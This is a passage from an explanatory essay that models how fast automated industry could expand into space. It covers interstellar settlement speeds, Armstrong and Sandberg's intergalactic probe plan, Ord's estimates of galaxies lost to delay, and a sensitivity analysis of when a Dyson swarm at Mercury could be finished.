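The last row is close to a case that the astronomer von Hoerner worked out in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) for a population growing at 2% a year. Even with ships that travel almost at light speed, the population reaches the limit at 150 light years, after about 500 years. Von Hoerner seems to have mistaken the volume within that distance, 500,000 cubic parsecs, for 500,000 stars. At the density of stars he gives, that volume would hold about 31,000, and the population would fill their habitable planets in about 380 years, so correcting an error of a factor of 17 shortens the time by only a quarter.

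After the crossover, each doubling takes longer than the last. A sphere doubles in volume when its radius grows by 26%. At half light speed, the next doubling takes 52 years when the frontier is 100 light years out, and 520 years when it is 1,000 light years out. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *the cassandra prophecy population problem*, describes this as cubic growth, which exponential growth outruns as easily as it would outrun linear growth.

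Matter is spread unevenly. Several light years of nearly empty space surround the solar system, so the switch to travel-limited growth would be abrupt. The two bright stars of Alpha Centauri together give off about twice as much light as the Sun, and capturing all of it would triple industry's power, a gain of 1.6 doublings. The trip alone would take almost nine years at half light speed, long enough for eight doublings at the old pace. On larger scales, the Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light years thick, so once the frontier passes its top and bottom, the matter within reach grows roughly with the square of distance instead of the cube.

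With slow craft, travel speed could become the limit much closer to the Sun. The Voyager 1 probe is leaving the solar system at about 17 km a second. At that speed and a one-year doubling time, the crossover is at 16 times Earth's distance from the Sun, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. The formula is only a rough guide at this scale, because planets hold most of the matter, but it suggests industry would need faster craft than today's to keep doubling every year in the outer solar system.

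### Short hops and long pauses

Settlers who move from star to star also have to stop and build new craft. If each hop covers d light years at speed v, and each stop lasts τ years, then

effective speed = d / (d/v + τ)

The next table uses hops of 5 light years. The last column gives the time to cover 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way.

| Speed of craft | Pause at each star | Effective speed | Time to cover 100,000 light years |
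|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 5 years | 9.1% | 1.1 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 500 years | 0.91% | 11 million years |
| 50% of light speed | 5 years | 33% | 300,000 years |
| 50% of light speed | 500 years | 0.98% | 10.2 million years |

If craft pause for 500 years at each star to replicate, making them travel five times as fast moves the frontier only 8% faster, compared with almost four times as fast if the pauses last five years. The pace of expansion between nearby stars can therefore still depend mostly on replication, even though growth can no longer be exponential.

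The 500-year pause is the replication time that Armstrong and Sandberg give for Freitas's interstellar probe. In Freitas's full schedule, a probe launches the next one 1,000 years after landing. Using that figure instead would roughly halve the effective speed again.

A five-year pause is probably too short for industry that doubles once a year, because equipment would grow only 32-fold. If a lander's equipment had to grow a millionfold before it could launch new craft, it would need 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pause would last 20 years, and the effective speed for craft travelling at half the speed of light would be 17% of light speed. If each doubling took 16 days, as in Binder's solar design, the pause would last less than a year and the effective speed would be about 46% of light speed.

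Craft that zigzag between stars also move outwards more slowly. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) describes a "coral model" of settlement that halves the ship speed to allow for this.

### Slow and fast settlement of the Milky Way

Estimates of how long it would take to settle the galaxy differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because of different assumptions about how long settlers pause at each star. In the 1970s Eric Jones simulated settlement with a Monte Carlo model, which uses random numbers to represent individual voyages. He found it hard to make the frontier move at less than about 10% of the ships' speed. At that 10% rate, ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would settle the galaxy in about ten million years. With hops of 5 light years, the pause at each star would be 450 years.

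Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, disputed this result. They treated settlement as a kind of diffusion, like the spread of muskrats across Europe after people introduced them there in 1905. In their model, the speed of the frontier is proportional to

distance between settled systems × √(population growth rate × share of people who emigrate each year)

Newman and Sagan assumed hops of about 10 light years, population growth of 0.01% a year, and one emigrant a year for every 100 million people. The frontier then advances by about a millionth of a parsec a year, or three millionths of light speed, which is slower than Voyager. Covering 100,000 light years would take about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Ship speed hardly matters in this model, and they remark that even faster-than-light travel would not change the result much.

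The models also differ in which planets send settlers. In Jones's model, every full planet keeps sending them, while in Newman and Sagan's, almost all settlers come from the frontier because older worlds need their resources to support their own people.

Newman and Sagan's numbers are a poor guide to automated industry. They assumed growth of 0.01% a year, or a doubling every 6,900 years, because they thought a civilisation that lasted long enough to build starships would have had to control its population. If machines doubled every year instead, the frontier would move 83 times as fast, but still at only 0.03% of light speed, because so few settlers leave. That emigration rate corresponds roughly to sending a space city of 10,000 people once a century, and probes without crews should cost far less. If industry put a thousandth of its mass into new craft each year, the formula would give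 up to 9% of light speed, before allowing for travel time.

Later work suggests that settlement could be faster. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) finds that settlers could readily fill the Milky Way even with conservative ship speeds and launch rates. It also reports the objection that population pressure is an unlikely reason to go, because migration between stars could hardly relieve overcrowding. Von Hoerner's calculation supports that objection, since even perfect ships would postpone overcrowding by only a few centuries.

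Settlers might also wait for reasons unrelated to building, in which case a faster doubling time would make no difference. In *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022), they wait for another star to drift close, which shortens the trip. In one scenario, waves of settlement are 64 million years apart if waiting takes half the time.

### Launching to every galaxy from one swarm

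Armstrong and Sandberg propose avoiding most of the pauses by sending probes straight from one Dyson swarm to every galaxy the probes can reach. When a probe arrives, its replicator (the part that copies itself) builds another swarm and sends probes to the stars of that galaxy. Two or three stages would reach every star within range, and three pauses of 500 years add up to 1,500 years. By comparison, crossing the Milky Way in hops of 5 light years would take 20,000 pauses, or ten million years.

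Launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, would bring the probes up to speed, so the probes would need fuel only to stop. The fuel needed for stopping limits how fast they can be launched. A fission rocket that can brake from 50% of light speed weighs about a million times as much as the replicator it carries, and one that can brake from 80% would weigh a trillion times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair faster probes with more powerful engines. The distances in the table are to the galaxies' present positions.

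| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance reached, in light years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
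| Launch time, 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The launch times are calculated for a swarm that turns a third of sunlight into usable power, uses all of that power for launching, and loses half of it in the launchers. In the six-hour case, the probes end up with as much energy as the Sun emits in one hour, which is less than it would take to lift all of Mercury's material into space.

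Launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass, which is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into oak trees. The upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from Freitas's design. The higher figure is closer to the designs engineers have worked out in any detail, and nobody knows how to fit a chip industry into 30 grams. A one-tonne replicator would take about 23 years to launch in the fusion case.

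The plan could still work with heavy replicators. The probes could aim for clusters or superclusters of galaxies and spread out from there, which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate would cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The 11,400 years would then fall to between 11 and 114 years. Armstrong also suggests using the power of more than one star.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to leave for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. Dust is a much weaker objection to the slower probes, because fewer than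 two would have to leave for one to arrive, or at most about a thousand with ten times as much dust. Dust is also thicker inside galaxies, so the main launch might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

### When replication time is negligible

Models of expansion between galaxies can ignore replication time because the trips are so long. A hop of a million light years takes two million years at half light speed, so by the hop formula a 500-year pause to replicate lowers the effective speed by only 0.025%. For this reason, Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, treats a civilisation as a sphere that grows at very nearly the speed of its craft. He also expects all such civilisations to settle on similar speeds, because launching gets much harder as craft approach light speed.

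*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) likewise uses one speed for every expanding civilisation. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) assumes no delay between reaching a region and filling it, although it notes that an earlier model by Olson can include such delays.

This simplification works much less well for short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg contrast their plan with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonies make short jumps and evolve over many generations to expand rapidly without saving resources for later. Over short jumps, colonies that paused for less time would pull ahead, so replication time would help decide which ones spread. Two or three generations would leave little time for such selection.

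### What a decade of delay costs

The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies are continually moving out of reach, even for light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that light leaving now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay puts about three of them out of reach. A ten-year delay would therefore put about 30 galaxies out of reach, fewer than one in 500 million.

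Slower craft can reach fewer galaxies, in proportion to the cube of their speed, but the share lost each year stays about the same. The table applies Ord's figures to Armstrong and Sandberg's three speeds.

| Speed | Galaxies within reach | Lost in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.5 billion | 4 |
| 80% of light speed | 10 billion | 15 |
| 99% of light speed | 19 billion | 29 |

These totals are higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because Ord counts more galaxies in the same volume and partly because Ord's craft keep up their speed. A coasting probe slows relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. At half light speed, craft that stopped along the way and accelerated again would reach about twice as far as a coasting probe. The stops would add almost nothing to the travel time, since they would be millions of light years apart. With Armstrong and Sandberg's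 smaller totals, a decade's delay would put fewer than ten galaxies out of reach even at the highest speed.

Ord argues that for most purposes the proportion of galaxies lost matters more than the number. On that view, a delay is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely or the craft slightly faster. At half light speed, a decade of extra work would be justified if it made the craft 10 centimetres a second faster. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Someone who counts every lost star equally might still object, since losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. The estimates assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, which Ord notes is not settled.

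The doubling time of industry hardly affects how much of the universe is within reach. Lengthening it from six months to five years would delay a Dyson swarm by 250 years, and in that time about 750 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would move out of reach.

A ten-year head start could matter much more between rivals who start from the same solar system. At half the speed of light, the first group would reach Proxima Centauri in eight and a half years, before the second group had set off. But the trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about five million years, so the second group would arrive first if its craft were just over two parts in a million faster.

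## Which assumptions move the projected dates most

A first Dyson swarm would come before travel speed became the limit, so its date depends on growth on Earth, growth in space, and heat. With central values for every stage, builders would finish a swarm at Mercury's orbit about 60 years after full automation. This projection is an illustration rather than a forecast, because several inputs are guesses and it assumes somebody wants to build the swarm.

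### From full automation to a finished swarm

| Stage | Years in the central case |
|---|---|
| Electricity output on Earth doubles | 4.3 |
| Builders prepare and land a seed factory | 3 |
| The factory and its products double 51.6 times | 51.6 |
| Growth slows while the factory still needs imports | 0.8 |
| Waste heat slows the lifting of rock from Mercury | 0.4 |
| Total | 60 |

The first stage assumes that people invest half of output and that new capital takes six months to start producing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the number of robots passing 20 million in about the fourth year, so there should be plenty of labour to build the seed factory by then.

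The seed factory weighs 100 tonnes. The total mass of the factory and everything it builds doubles every year until it equals the mass of the swarm, and nearly all the mass added in the last few doublings is collectors. If the collectors are iron film 0.001 mm thick, the swarm weighs 3.3 × 10^20 kg. Until the factory reaches full closure, it makes 95% of its own mass and imports the rest.

If full automation arrives in 2040, the swarm is complete in about 2100. The next table gives the range for each input.

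| Input | Fast | Central | Slow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | Binder's two example dates for human-level AI, and their midpoint |
| First doubling on Earth | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 6.7 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| Preparing and landing the seed | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | Freitas and Zachary; a guess; *Guided Self Replicating Factory* |
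| Seed mass | 443 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 7.7 tonnes | Freitas; NASA's 1980 study; Metzger and colleagues |
| World launches per year | 31,940 tonnes | 3,194 tonnes | 319 tonnes | *Jonathan's Space Pages*, then ten times more and less |
| Full closure after landing | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | Metzger and colleagues for the central value; guesses for the others |
| Doubling time off Earth | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion* for the first two; Forethought for the slow value |
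| Lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| Learning | Growth rate doubles every three doublings | None | None | Forethought |
| Collector weight per square metre | 0.8 g | 7.9 g | 3,920 g | Pinault and colleagues; Armstrong and Sandberg for the other two |
| Joules wasted on Mercury per joule of lifting | 1/9 | 1 | 9 | A guess; *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*; Armstrong and Sandberg |

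With fast learning, the doubling time falls no lower than one month. This is the slow end of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which estimates that a short-lived solar grid could double every ten days to a month, even if each link in its supply chain added a twelve-day delay.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table ranks the inputs by how far the completion date moves when each one changes from its fast value to its slow value, with the other inputs at their central values.

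| Input | Change with the fast value | Change with the slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Collector weight | −4 years | +1,400 years |
| Doubling time off Earth | −21 years | +102 years |
| Learning | −37 years | – |
| Date of full automation | −10 years | +10 years |
| Heat wasted on Mercury | under −1 year | +19 years |
| Date of full closure | −1 year | +17 years |
| Lag | −6 years | +11 years |
| Preparing and landing the seed | −2 years | +7 years |
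| Launch capacity, with the seed in proportion | −3 years | +3 years |
| First doubling on Earth | −2 years | +2 years |
| Seed mass alone | −1 year | +3 years |

Ten times more launch capacity could deliver a seed ten times as heavy and ten times the imports. The off-Earth industry would then be ten times as large at every point before full closure, which puts it 3.3 doublings ahead. At one doubling a year, that saves 3.3 years, whether closure comes early or late.

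Companies may well launch ten times as much as they do today before anyone plans a swarm. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, SpaceX's Starship is the only near-term way to put data centres in orbit at scale. If Starship succeeds, it could transform the space industry in the 2030s but bring the swarm forward by only a few years.

The doubling time matters much more because it applies to all 51.6 doublings. Tripling it from one year to three adds 102 years. Halving it to six months saves 21 years rather than 26, because machines that double faster run short of imports sooner. Later, they also produce collectors faster than Mercury can shed the heat from lifting rock.

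Heat can affect the projected dates more than either launch capacity or doubling time. With collectors half a millimetre thick, it sets a minimum of about 1,400 years at 2,000 K, though using thin film or mining asteroids would mostly avoid this limit. A moderate design, with supports weighing ten times as much as the film, would still add 28 years to the central case.

The ranking also depends on how wide a range each input gets. The slow value for the lag before equipment starts producing is one year, the longest in Binder's main results. If the lag were five years for all off-Earth equipment, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for collectors, the equipment's doubling time would rise from one year to 2.6 years and the swarm would take 83 years longer. The lag would then move from seventh place to third.

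### Slow and fast cases

The joint cases change all the inputs together, except the lag. The fast and slow doubling times already include a lag, so adding another would count the same delay twice.

| Case | Years after full automation | Swarm complete |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs fast | 11 | 2041 |
| All inputs central | 60 | 2100 |
| All inputs slow, but with thin film | 196 | 2246 |
| All inputs slow, with half-millimetre collectors | 12,800 | about 14,800 |

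The last case is unrealistic because a civilisation facing a 12,800-year job would redesign the collectors. The third row is a better slow case.

In the fast case, preparations on Earth take 3.4 years, the factory takes another five to reach full closure, and the remaining growth takes three. Closure becomes one of the most important inputs. Reaching it in year ten instead of year five adds almost five years, while starting with a doubling time of one year instead of six months adds about five weeks. The savings in the ranking table can't be added together, because the initial doubling time hardly matters once industry learns quickly.

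Multiplying separate probabilities would also be the wrong way to estimate the chance of the fast case. If a forecaster gives each of five inputs (the doubling time, learning, closure, the lag and the time to prepare the seed) a 20% chance of taking its fast value, multiplying gives a 0.2^5, or 0.03%, chance that all five do. That figure would be correct only if the inputs were independent.

But the same AI engineers and robots would work on all five inputs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI engineering is extremely good, in which case each input has an 80% chance of being fast. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each input still has a 20% chance of being fast overall, but the chance that all five are fast is 6.6%, about 200 times higher than if they were independent. Slow values would cluster too. If robots struggled to make chips on the Moon, for example, closure would come late, and the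 factory would probably grow slowly as well.

If full automation came in 2050 instead of 2030, the projected dates might slip by less than 20 years, because the first doubling on Earth could be quicker. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before full automation arrives, and a later arrival would give that shift longer to happen.

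### Continuing the present launch trend

A forecaster could instead ignore automation and extend the launch statistics. In *Jonathan's Space Pages*, yearly payload grew from 2024 to 2025 at a rate that would double it every three years. If that continued, the total launched after 2025 would reach the mass of the thin-film swarm in about 2159. The trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 2.5 years, gives 2137, and the average growth rate over the whole space age gives about 2430.

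The trend's 2137 date is only 37 years later than the central projection, although the trend's doubling time is two and a half times as long. The difference is this small because the trend starts with thousands of tonnes in 2025, while the off-Earth factory starts with 100 tonnes in 2047.

This agreement is not evidence for either date. On the 2.5-year trend, rockets would have to lift more than three billion tonnes in 2075, which is more than the world's current annual steel output. Launches could grow that much only if something like an industrial explosion had already happened. The trend may not last the decade, since launches grew little in the first half of 2026. If launches stayed at the 2025 level, launching the swarm's mass would take about 100 trillion years.

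The date also depends on what counts as a Dyson swarm. The Mars-based swarm in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* would generate 18.35 terawatts within fifty years. A swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into usable power would generate almost seven trillion times as much, a difference of about 43 doublings.

### Possible or likely?

All these dates assume that people choose to expand as fast as they can. So Vasco Grilo's objection to Binder's work also applies here: it shows what is possible but gives little indication of what is likely. An input-output table can be used to calculate how much steel a growing economy needs, but not whether voters, owners or governments will want the growth.

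Armstrong and Sandberg also set motives aside. They think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology, but that it would be expensive and probably nobody would try. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. If industry off Earth grew by 3% a year, the 51.6 doublings would take about 1,200 years.

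The one direct forecast comes from a question that will_aldred (2024) posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do. By late 2025, 46 forecasters had given a combined probability of 0.3%.

That number is weak evidence about whether people will ever build a swarm. In the central projection, the seed factory lands more than seven years after full automation, so someone who fully accepted the projection would also expect no construction within five years. On a related question, 28 forecasters expected annual world energy use to reach about 422,000 terawatt-hours five years after AGI, roughly 2.7 times today's level. Binder's model, with half of output invested and a half-year lag, gives about 2.5 times as much electricity after five years. These forecasters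 seem to expect rapid growth on Earth, but not a swarm soon afterwards.

### Consumption, regulation and rivalry

Some of the most important inputs are choices, such as how much of its output an economy consumes. Binder's figure for an economy that consumes half its output is a doubling every 20 months. If industry off Earth grew at that rate, the swarm would come about 33 years later.

The effect of regulation depends on whether it delays growth once or slows every doubling. A ten-year ban on automated factories would delay the swarm by ten years. A permit process that added three months to each doubling would delay it by about 13 years. Moorhouse summarises Binder's main result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The faster estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely, so a forecaster who expects permit delays to remain has to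 add them to that estimate.

People could also decide to stop. Forethought accepts that humans may choose not to pursue explosive industrial growth beyond a certain point.

Binder answers that such restraint is unstable because competition would lead someone to build the robots. If one American state banned them, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the technology, and the temptation would never fade.

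The military stakes make this argument stronger. With a one-year doubling time, a country that started two years before an equal rival would have four times the rival's output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether having twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year lead in technology. They also consider why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building industry, even if they lost the race to develop AGI.

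Competition is a good reason to expect robot factories on Earth, but a weaker one to expect a Dyson swarm. A factory that can make weapons helps a country within a year or two, whereas most of a swarm's power arrives in the last few of its 50 or so doublings. Rivals could also see the work on Mercury and would have decades to object. The country with the most industry might be able to enforce a ban on swarms rather than break it. But a half-built swarm would supply far more power than Earth can use, so once several countries had industry in space, each would have reason to keep up with the others.

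Everyone on Earth would also have reason to want a say in the design. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a calculation that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. A complete swarm at Mercury's orbit would block Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap, which would have to be a band covering about 0.7% of the swarm's area to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth all year.

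The builders would also need to direct the swarm's waste heat away from Earth. Otherwise Earth could receive nearly as much infrared from the swarm as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. These precautions would be a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the project, but a group racing its rivals might skip them.

### Engineering studies with stated AI assumptions

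Research could narrow some of the ranges, even if it can't predict what people will choose. Epoch AI proposes engineering studies that would start from stated assumptions about AI. For example, researchers could assume that AI systems can replace any remote worker and that each copy runs on one H100, a data-centre chip. They would estimate how long these systems would take to develop a particular technology, then repeat the estimate for systems that think a hundred times faster.

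Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain by pointing out that engineers have sometimes seen far ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, so these cases show that the method can work but not how often it does.

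To address the other objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI suggests studying a billion AI systems that merely match the best human experts. If these could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. Otherwise, the study would at least show which abilities or resources were missing.

For a Dyson swarm, the three years allowed for preparing the seed are an obvious assumption to examine first. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that the groups working on its parts are separate and underfunded. A study could specify a 100-tonne lunar factory, list the machines in it that nobody has built, and estimate how many months of physical testing each would need with unlimited AI engineers. Doing the same for a lunar chip plant would help replace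 the guesses for closure, which range from five to thirty years.
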